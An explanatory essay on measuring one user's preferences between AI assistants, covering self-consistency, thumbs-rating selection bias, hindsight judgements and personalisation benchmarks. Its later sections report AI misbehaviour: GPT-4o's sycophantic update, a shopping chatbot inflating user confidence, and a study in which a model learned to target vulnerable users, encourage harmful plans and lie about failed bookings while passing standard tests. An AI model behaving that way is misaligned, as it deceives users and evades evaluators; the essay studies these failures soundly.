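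Asking people to explain their choices helps less than one might expect. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected reply labelled as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Wu concludes that asking people for a preference partly creates it. However, the participants were judging strangers' conversations and couldn't see the two replies side by side while explaining their choices. People may be more likely to notice a swap when the replies answer their own questions.

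### Why self-consistency sets a ceiling

Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked again or in another format. It limits how well anything can predict that person's answers.

Suppose the nurse has a real preference on every pair but records the wrong one with probability e. If she judges the same pair twice and her mistakes are independent, her two answers match when both are right or both are wrong. Her rate of repeating herself, r, is then

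r = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2

If the user repeats her choice 80% of the time, the chance e that a recorded answer differs from her real preference is (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 11%. A program that correctly predicted her real preference on every pair would still match only about 89% of her recorded answers, so the other 11% should not count against it.

The true ceiling may be even lower, because people don't make mistakes evenly across pairs. If the nurse is certain about 60% of the pairs and picks at random on the 40% where she has no preference, she still repeats herself 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but the best possible predictor also scores only 80%. A repeat rate of 80% therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

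Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. If the nurse remembers her first answer, or always picks the option on the left, she will repeat herself without telling the evaluator anything more about what she wants. A predictor that learned such a habit could exceed the ceiling by predicting her mistakes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it is correct. If flattery sways a user every time, her answers are reliable but not valid.

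### How often people repeat themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

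With 68% agreement, the formula gives an error rate of 20% and a ceiling between 68% and 80%. These figures are rough because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%.

The researchers then trained a program to predict these preferences, and it reached 72.8% accuracy on comparisons with a clear preference. People agreed with themselves on only 73.9% of such comparisons, which puts the ceiling on accuracy at roughly 74–85%, so much of the gap between 72.8% and 100% may be impossible for any program to close.

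Other studies report higher consistency, but their tasks are easier to repeat. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, reports average consistency of 81.72% when respondents answered the same questions again, but its measure gives partial credit for numerical answers close to the first. Kirk and colleagues compared formats within a single session and found that the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

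A reversed answer can have several causes, and Harvey and colleagues argue that each needs its own remedy. The nurse may have clicked the wrong button, read the question differently, or found the two answers equally good. Clearer wording would help only if the nurse had read the question differently.

### How many comparisons one person must make

Suppose the nurse would pick B in 60% of comparisons over the long run. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a winner when she has no preference. The standard approximation for the number of comparisons is

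n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the share she picks. With p = 0.6, n is about 194. All 194 have to come from her. They should also involve different requests, since asking about one request 194 times would reveal only what she thinks of that pair.

If the 60% describes the choices she records, it already includes her mistakes. If it describes her real preferences, her mistakes pull the recorded share towards 50%, so she has to make more comparisons. The last column below assumes that she gives the same answer 80% of the time when a comparison is repeated, and that she makes mistakes equally often on every pair.

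| Share preferring B | Comparisons needed if this is the recorded share | Comparisons needed if this is the share before mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,306 |
| 60% | 194 | 325 |
| 70% | 47 | 80 |
| 80% | 20 | 34 |

A strong preference shows up within a week or two of ordinary use. A weak one may not be worth detecting, and an evaluator can reasonably tell a user that two assistants are too close to tell apart. Ratings can reduce the number of comparisons needed because they record the size of each difference. If the nurse's rating differences follow a bell curve and she uses the scale consistently, detecting a 60% preference takes about 123 pairs of ratings instead of 194 choices.

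### Judging before and after the consequences

More comparisons won't help if the user lacks the information to judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. When users rate a conversation as it ends, they are partly guessing how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess.

Their measure of how well a shopper did, which they call true utility, works as follows. A purchase that fails the shopper's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the chatbot leaves her 90% sure that a certain model is 8K. If buying it would score 0.8 when it is 8K, she expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 and rates the conversation accordingly. The chatbot raises her rating by making her more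 confident, even if the television is not 8K and she actually scores −1.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, using a larger model to play the shopper and judge the conversations. For one version, the larger model judged each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In similar training runs with immediate judgements, satisfaction kept rising while true utility fell. In one run, utility fell below zero, which means the simulated shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

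The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per version in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

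| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would conclude that the two versions tied. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained version, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. How far to trust immediate ratings therefore seems to depend on whether developers trained the assistant to earn high ones.

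The experiment made hindsight unusually easy because one fact settled whether the purchase was good, participants learned it within minutes, and the experimenters had set the requirement. The nurse's explanation of beta blockers may not prove useful until an exam two months later, if at all. Luck also affects judgements made in hindsight, because people tend to blame good advice that turned out badly. Judgements don't necessarily become accurate with time either. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

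*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the idea that people judge unfinished work by imagining where it will lead, and builds a training method on that idea. Recent studies with real users still rely largely on immediate judgements. Kirk and colleagues collected all their judgements in sessions averaging 52 minutes, and they ask over what time horizon people prefer the models they picked. The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured consistency, and participants learned nothing new about the answers in between.

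### A protocol for one user

The following plan would let the nurse compare assistants A and B in about six weeks, at seven judgements a day.

1. Before starting, fix the question and the number of comparisons. "Which answer would you rather have received?" is a reasonable wording, followed by "much or slightly?". She must pick one, so that the error formula applies. Stopping as soon as one assistant is ahead would make a false winner more likely.
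2. Take 200 of her own requests as they arise and get an answer from each assistant. Remove names and other giveaways, and toss a coin for which answer appears first. Leave the lengths alone, but record them.
3. Ask the question as soon as she has read both answers. With 200 comparisons, an assistant needs at least 115 wins before the result is unlikely to be chance.
4. After a week, show her 40 of the pairs again with the order reversed and her earlier choice hidden. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of personalised robots, uses repeated questions in the same way, to separate a participant's real preferences from careless answers. Keep these repeats out of the 200. They give her self-consistency, though only to within about 12 percentage points either way.
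5. Choose another 40 pairs at random and show them after a week too, again with the order reversed, but this time with what she couldn't have known at first, such as a pharmacist's note on any errors. Ask the same question.

The plain repeats make the delayed question easier to interpret. If she reverses 20% of her choices on a second look and 45% when she also sees the pharmacist's notes, the notes probably account for the extra 25 points. If both figures are near 20%, her first impressions were about as good as her informed ones, and the evaluator can rely on the quick question for requests like these. If she tends to pick longer answers at first but rejects them after seeing the notes, their length was probably misleading her.

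## Interpreting thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is much easier for a nurse on night shifts than doing six weeks of blind comparisons. Most assistants already put these buttons under their answers, and developers collect the clicks without asking users for anything more. But users press the buttons rarely and not at random, so the answers they rate differ systematically from the ones they don't rate. The resulting error is called selection bias.

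### How a rating comes about

A developer receives a rating only if the user notices the button, has an opinion about the answer and thinks rating it is worth the interruption, so very few answers are rated. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant. The programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%), or roughly half a rating per person over the nine weeks. At that rate, one user would need about eight years to give 25 ratings, and even 25 ratings can easily favor the worse assistant.

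In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about why they did or didn't give feedback. They sought out people who had given feedback, so their sample can't show how common rating is. Of 78 people who had given none, 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing.

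Users who gave feedback were often not just reporting their own satisfaction. Among the 152 who had written comments as well as pressing a button, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by comments on their particular use, bug reports and suggestions for new features. A thumbs-down from such a person may be a bug report on behalf of other users. It may also mean that the answer was wrong, too long or not what they had hoped to hear. Users of the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined also could not revise a rating later, so if the nurse approved an explanation on Monday and discovered on Thursday that it was wrong, her thumbs-up would stand.

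When developers pool feedback from many people, they have to consider who rates as well as which answers they rate. In the survey, for example, daily users were more likely than others to have pressed the buttons. An evaluator who studies only the nurse can ignore differences in who rates, but still has to consider which answers the nurse rates.

### How selective rating distorts the result

Suppose assistant B gives the nurse 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are good by her standards. She is busy, so she rates only 1% of the good ones, always with a thumbs-up. Bad answers annoy her, so she rates 5% of those, always with a thumbs-down. The evaluator receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so only 44% of her ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers were good.

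In general,

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (good answers / bad answers) × (a / b)

where a is her chance of rating a good answer and b her chance of rating a bad one. In this case the assistant gave four good answers for every bad one, and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, or eight thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down. Waiting for more clicks doesn't help. After 100,000 answers, the positive share would still be about 44%.

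Selection can also make an assistant look better than it is. In the feedback on Claude that Sharma and colleagues analysed, 79.8% of 563,612 ratings were thumbs-up. The ratings alone are consistent with about 95% of all answers being good, if users were five times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, as the nurse was, or with about 44%, if they were five times as likely to rate a good one.

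Trends have the same weakness. The share of thumbs-up for Claude rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Claude may have improved, but the people rating it, or the things they rate, may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic errors, users could have fewer such errors to complain about, so other kinds of conversations would make up more of the feedback.

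An evaluator who only wants to know which of two assistants the nurse prefers can ignore the bias if a/b is the same for both, because the one with more good answers will then also have the higher share of thumbs-up. But an assistant can change the user's rating habits. Suppose assistant A is so friendly that the nurse rates 2% of its good answers instead of 1%, while still rating 5% of its bad ones. Even if only 700 of A's 1,000 answers are good, it gets 14 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, or 48% positive, which is higher than B's 44%.

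### Correcting for the missing ratings

An evaluator who knew the nurse's rating habits could easily correct for them. She rates one good answer in 100 and one bad answer in 20, so each thumbs-up stands for 100 good answers and each thumbs-down for 20 bad ones. Her 8 thumbs-up then represent 800 good answers and her 10 thumbs-down represent 200 bad ones, which gives the true figure of 80% good. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because each observation counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed.

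The corrected figure is still imprecise because it depends on very few clicks. Even if the nurse's habits stay the same, she might by chance press thumbs-up 5 times in one batch of 1,000 answers and 11 times in another. If she pressed thumbs-down 10 times in both, the corrected share would be 71% in the first batch and 85% in the second.

A greater obstacle is that the evaluator normally doesn't know a and b. To work out how often the nurse rates good answers, the evaluator would need to know how many good answers she received, which is what the ratings were supposed to reveal. Many different habits fit the same 18 clicks:

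| Chance she rates a good answer | Chance she rates a bad answer | Good answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 800 |
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 444 |
| 4% | 1.25% | 200 |

Usage logs can help correct for only some of the reasons a user rates some answers and not others. If a nurse rarely rates answers on night shifts, the evaluator can use the logged times to give more weight to the few ratings she leaves at night. But if she rates an answer because it is bad, the evaluator can't correct for that from the log, which has no record of the answer's quality apart from her rating.

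A better approach is for the assistant's software to pick 5% of the nurse's requests at random, before it answers them, and ask her to rate those answers. The quality of an answer then can't affect whether she is asked about it. Out of 1,000 answers, she would be asked to rate about 50, and if she rated them all, about 40 would get a thumbs-up. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, but the estimate would no longer be biased towards the answers that annoyed her. The evaluator can also ask more often about requests that matter more, such as questions about drug doses, and use the known chances of asking to weight the ratings.

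She will sometimes ignore the request, perhaps because the answer irritated her, but the evaluator will know how many ratings are missing. Suppose she responds to 40 of the 50 requests, with 32 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. The share of good answers among the 50 is 64% if all ten answers she skipped were bad, and 84% if all ten were good. Her 18 voluntary clicks left 982 answers unrated, so the same calculation gives a range from 0.8% to 99%.

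Asking B to rate randomly chosen answers can also make her voluntary clicks more useful. If a month of these ratings shows that about 80% of the answers she received were good, or about 800 answers, then her 8 voluntary thumbs-up cover roughly 1% of the good ones. The evaluator can use that rate to weight her clicks in later months, as long as her rating habits stay the same.

### Reading the user's next message

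Users who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still react in their next message. Nam and colleagues estimated programmers' satisfaction from these messages, treating a reply such as "this doesn't work" as feedback on the previous answer. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. It tended to rate pasted error logs as if they expressed anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate the programmer's own words from the log, then scored those words again.

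About 8% of turns contained a positive or negative written reaction, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Over nine weeks, programmers left an average of about eight such reactions each, compared with 0.5 thumbs ratings. Two researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the program's labels matched their final labels 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%). Thumbs ratings were significantly associated with clear written reactions, but only 32 turns had both.

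Reading users' messages for reactions doesn't remove selection bias, however. About 7% of turns drew a negative reaction and only 1% a positive one, whereas thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down four to one for Claude. The products and users differ, but Nam and colleagues offer an explanation that probably applies widely. Users have to say what was wrong with an answer to get a better one, but they can move on without comment once they have what they need.

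The method also can't score conversations that end after one answer, which were about a third of the total. These might include assistant B's best answers to the nurse, who can read three lines and go back to her patient. B also ends by asking her a question, so it will get more replies than A, and the two assistants' scores would cover different shares of their answers.

Still, the wording of a follow-up can help explain other measurements. Conversations with negative reactions averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A developer who treated more turns as a sign of engagement would therefore have mistaken frustration for engagement. Programmers with more negative scores in the first four weeks were also less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which is too weak to predict whether any particular person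 will leave.

Nam and colleagues point out that their scores measure the user's perception of an answer, so a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Clicks also measure perception, even when they respond to a random request for a rating. Weighting and random requests can show what share of answers the nurse would approve if she rated them all, but not whether she would be right to approve them.

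### What users approve of

A January 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is relevant to this second problem. They examined what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't their own judgement, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

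The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is how likely a conversation is to have one of these effects. They graded each of the three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant that leaves a minor factual error uncorrected creates mild potential to distort beliefs, one that validates a questionable belief creates moderate potential, and one that confirms a delusion creates severe potential. For value judgements, the potential is moderate when a user asks the assistant to judge whether they are a good person. For actions, it is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

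One Claude model screened out plainly technical conversations, and another graded the rest. The researchers ran these classifiers through Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without showing them to the analysts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

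The researchers studied what users thought of such conversations using rated ones from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds received above-average approval. This pattern also held within individual subject areas, so it isn't just that people who discuss their relationships rate more generously.

Approval was below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, which they often regretted, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore be reasonably good at detecting harm the user has noticed, and nearly useless for harm the user hasn't. Even when users regret something, the developer learns of it only if they return to the same conversation to express it. Someone who sends a message the assistant wrote, loses a friend over it and never mentions it again will leave no feedback,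 or perhaps a thumbs-up from before they sent it.

Sharma and colleagues caution that the people who gave ratings chose to do so, and may have picked conversations that went unusually well or badly. They also compared each rating with the whole conversation up to that point, so they can't tell which answer prompted it. They still argue that if users had noticed this kind of influence and disliked it, some sign of that should have appeared in the ratings.

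Selection could also account for some of the gap. A user who has spent an hour hearing that she is right may be more inclined to press thumbs-up than one who has just received a spreadsheet formula, even if both are equally satisfied. The higher share of thumbs-up would then reflect a higher a rather than greater approval. The grading is also uncertain. In validation tests, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but this measure counts mild and moderate as agreeing, and the comparison of thumbs-up rates depends on separating those two levels.

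### Training on clicks

These biases do more damage when developers train an assistant to earn thumbs-up clicks. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model began praising virtually any idea a user proposed, including harmful ones. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in future.

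OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. According to the post, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have added to the problem.

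OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't reveal the fault. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and compared versions by those users' clicks, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win clicks should do well on a test that counts them. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some expert testers had raised concerns about ChatGPT's manner, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because its test results were positive.

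Developers can limit the influence of users' clicks on an assistant by training a preference model, which scores answers, to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers among its picks barely changed. The model showed little of the bias toward disempowering answers found in users' clicks, but it also did little to correct that bias.

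GPT-4o flattered users in general, but an earlier experiment suggests that a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model answered thousands of requests, and a second language model played the users and rated the answers. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

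Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful tactics could win their approval. When all users were gameable, the model learned such tactics within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and when a flight booking failed without the user seeing, it claimed the booking had succeeded. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

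Tests that average over users easily miss this. An evaluator who read the conversations of 20 users chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the 2%. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored the same as it had before training.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up 75% of it, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

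The experiment used small models from 2024 and no real people, so it can't show how often this happens in products. But the mechanism requires only that some users give feedback unwisely and that the model has information identifying them, which a personalised assistant has in plenty. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a great deal about themselves. They expect the problem to be worse where developers train a separate model for each user. Asking for ratings at random times wouldn't expose it, because the targeted users sincerely approve of the answers they get. Someone else would have to fact-check the answers the assistant gives to that particular user, with her profile and history in place.

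## Building a test from the user's own history

Most users have left plenty of evidence about themselves before anyone asks them for a rating. The nurse has two years of sent emails, old conversations with her assistant and a folder of study notes. An evaluator can hide the most recent part of this record, give an assistant the rest, and test it on the hidden part.

1. Collect the user's past requests, texts, choices or ratings, each with its date.
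2. Pick a cut-off date. Earlier items form the history, and later ones form the test.
3. Build everything the assistant will have about the user, such as stored memories or a written profile, from the history alone.
4. For each test item, give the assistant the situation the user faced, such as the email she was answering, but not what she did.
5. Compare the assistant's output with what she did. Then repeat the test with no history, and again with a stranger's.

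The history the assistant can read has to come before the tasks it is tested on. A random split would let the assistant read Thursday's emails before drafting Wednesday's, which never happens in real use.

The test includes a stranger's history because any example can help a model, whoever wrote it. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that established this kind of test, had a small language model write subject lines for people's emails. On a scale where 1 means the same words as the real subject line, the model scored 0.38 with no history, 0.47 with one random email from anybody in the dataset, and 0.59 with the most relevant of the author's own emails. Almost half of the improvement therefore came from seeing what a subject line looks like, rather than from the author's own history.

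That result comes from a version of LaMP that tests on people absent from the training data, which suits a developer expecting new users. A second version splits each person's record by date, as in the steps above. Both versions cover the same seven tasks. In three of them, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite, which tag a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will award. In the other four, it writes a headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a tweet as a particular person would.

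### Ways of scoring the hidden part

The simplest score for written text is its overlap with what the user wrote. LaMP uses a family of measures called ROUGE. In its common form, the single-word version is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the draft + words in the user's text)

If the nurse's real subject line was "Friday shift swap", a draft that reads "Swap Friday shift" scores 1 and "Can anyone cover me on the 14th?" scores 0, although her colleagues would understand either. Word overlap is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it treats one acceptable answer as the only one. She might not write the same line twice herself, so her consistency also limits this score.

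Predicting the user's choices avoids that problem, because a predicted choice between two papers or two answers is either right or wrong. In LaMP's date-based version, the model picked the cited paper 63% of the time without the researcher's history and 71% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Some choices are poor tests of personalisation, however. Predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text of the review was easy without any history, and adding the history only reduced the average error from 0.28 to 0.25 stars. A correct prediction also shows only that the model has learned the user's habits, which may include choosing answers that flatter them.

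A third approach is to search the record for preferences and check whether new answers follow them. If the nurse once said that she doesn't eat meat, a judge can look for meat in a meal plan she has never seen. This is the only one of the three methods that can score a new answer without a matching answer from the user, which is probably why recent benchmarks tend to use it. But someone has to infer her preferences from the record, and a wrong inference distorts every score that depends on it.

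### Real people and reconstructed ones

Three benchmarks from 2026 apply these ideas to assistants, and they differ in how much of the user is real.

The turn-level satisfaction benchmark by Wang and colleagues is closest to real users' judgements. They recruited 115 Chinese speakers, who held 1,833 conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. The researchers set the tasks but told participants to follow their own needs. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's replies one by one, 8,060 in all, which largely avoids the selection bias of voluntary clicks. About 84% of the replies received a 4 or a 5.

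Wang and colleagues split the record by subject instead of by date. To predict how someone will rate travel advice, a system may use that person's ratings of recipes, gifts and lessons, but not of travel. This tests whether what the system has learned about a person applies to a new kind of request, but not whether it still applies six months later.

They also use the conversations to compare newer models. A model receives a real conversation up to some point and writes the next reply. The participant never saw that reply, so an automatic evaluator rates it instead, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with participants' own. Every history-based test lacks the user's reaction to the new reply, because the record contains only reactions to the old assistant's answers.

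*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 long, real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with language models. A model extracted facts and preferences about each user, and human annotators checked them. GPT-5.2 then wrote the new requests and reference answers, which two annotators also reviewed, but no one consulted the original users at any stage.

AlpsBench has four tasks: extract information about the user, update it after a new conversation, find the relevant item among many, and use it in an answer. The best model's extractions scored 0.67 on F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items that the model extracted. The best score for updating was 0.78. Strong models found the relevant item more easily, and two still succeeded about 95% of the time among 1,000 irrelevant items. Models had the most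 trouble with what users only implied. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the facts users stated directly but only 0.3% of those they implied.

A language model reconstructed the 150 users in *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) from the anonymised records of real people on a commercial platform. It wrote each user a profile and then twelve weeks of app activity, 143,008 records in total. The researchers deleted the real records afterwards. The invented users' spending resembled real spending much more closely than when the model worked without those records, but not as closely as the spending of two groups of real users resembled each other.

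Each invented user has two requests, such as planning a journey, and a judge scores the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 means an answer that would suit anybody. Without the activity log, the 19 models averaged between 1.8 and 2.3. The highest average was 3.90 with the whole log and 4.07 with only the relevant records. All 19 models scored higher with only the relevant records than with the whole log, so an assistant given more of a user's history may serve that user worse.

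| | Whose history | Test requests | Standard for a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP, split by date | Real people | Their own later items | What they wrote or chose |
| Turn-level benchmark | Recruited participants | Their own messages on set tasks | Their ratings, or predicted ratings for new replies |
| AlpsBench | Real people | Written by GPT-5.2 | Information extracted by a model and checked by annotators |
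| LUNAR | Reconstructed people | Written by a model from real examples | Criteria derived from the invented records |

A high score on LUNAR shows that a model can find and use patterns in a plausible life, but not that any real person would have welcomed its answers.

### Ranking models from one user's votes

Past votes can also show which model a user prefers. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. They compared each personal ranking with the aggregate ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

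With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04. The correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users and below 0.5 for 94%. The researchers also ranked models by Elo, the rating system from chess. Each model starts at 1,000 points. A win moves points from the loser to the winner, and a more surprising result moves more points. A win over an equally rated model is worth 16 points. With Elo, the average correlation was 0.43, and correlations for individual users ranged from −0.32 to 0.90.

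Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the aggregate serves most users poorly. They consider Bradley–Terry more sensitive to individual taste, and suggest that Elo looks closer to the aggregate because it smooths out differences between users.

That explanation is hard to accept. Each user's Elo ratings come from that user's votes alone, and every model starts level, so any smoothing pulls the ratings towards each other, not towards the crowd's ranking. If people's preferences had nothing to do with the aggregate, their Elo rankings would also have a correlation near zero with it. Both calculations used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo comes from the method. Bradley–Terry scores are unstable when votes are few. If a model won the only time a user saw it, its best-fitting score is infinite unless the software imposes a limit, so one lucky win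 can put it at the top. The figure of 0.04 therefore probably exaggerates how much people disagree.

Even 0.43 needs a comparison. These users asked 59 different questions each on average. If that means about 59 votes, and each vote involves two of the 20 models, then a user saw each model about six times. Someone who agreed with the crowd completely would still produce a somewhat scrambled ranking from so little data. A rough formula for the correlation to expect from such a person is

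expected correlation = √(V / (V + 4/n))

where n is how often the user saw each model, V is the variance of the models' true Bradley–Terry scores, and 4/n approximates the error in a score estimated from n close contests. V depends on how unequal the models are. The table gives two cases, according to how often a model one standard deviation above average beats an average one.

| Votes from the user | Expected correlation if the better model wins 67% | Expected correlation if it wins 60% |
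|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 59 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

With 59 votes, a user with no personal taste would show a correlation of 0.44 to 0.64, and the observed Elo average was 0.43. Having so few votes could therefore explain between about three-fifths and nearly all of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation of 1. This is a rough estimate because the calculation ignores ties and uneven pairings. The confidence interval that Gârbacea and colleagues report for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, doesn't resolve this uncertainty because it measures the precision of the average across users, not of each user's ranking.

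Two checks could help distinguish personal taste from chance variation in a user's votes. An evaluator could split each person's votes at random into halves, rank the models from each half, and compare the two rankings. If a user's two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the aggregate, there is no sign of personal taste. The evaluator could also keep each user's list of contests, generate the winners from the aggregate scores, and repeat the whole analysis. The users' actual correlation with the aggregate would be evidence of individual preferences only if it were clearly below the simulated one.

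Some real differences between users almost certainly exist. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports that the global ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of Arena votes, partly because Arena often pairs models of similar rank. But random noise wouldn't explain the advantage of rankings built within one language. Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted people's model scores from the topics they asked about and how they wrote. For Elo scores, the error was 35% lower than if they had guessed the average. But they chose their model's design by its results on the same 18 users they tested it on, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new people. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), differences between voters in Arena data can also look the same as an effect of comparing two similar answers, which could occur even if all voters were alike.

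More data of the usual kind won't help much, because each user casts so few votes. Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). Someone prepared to cast 59 votes would learn more by comparing two or three models than by comparing twenty. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a leaderboard that could supply the shortlist. For any model left out of its top places, at most a small share of users prefer that model to all the models listed there, and that share shrinks as the list grows.

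### When the record misleads

Information from after the cut-off can get into the history. Suppose the evaluator tests on the nurse's requests from April, but the assistant's profile of her dates from June and mentions that she passed her exam in May. The assistant could then answer her April requests using something that hadn't happened yet. To prevent this, the evaluator has to rebuild the profile as it would have stood at the cut-off. Public text causes a similar problem, since a model may have read the test items in training. Salemi and colleagues used a private collection of emails partly for this reason, but their headlines came from the Huffington Post, so a model may have already seen them.

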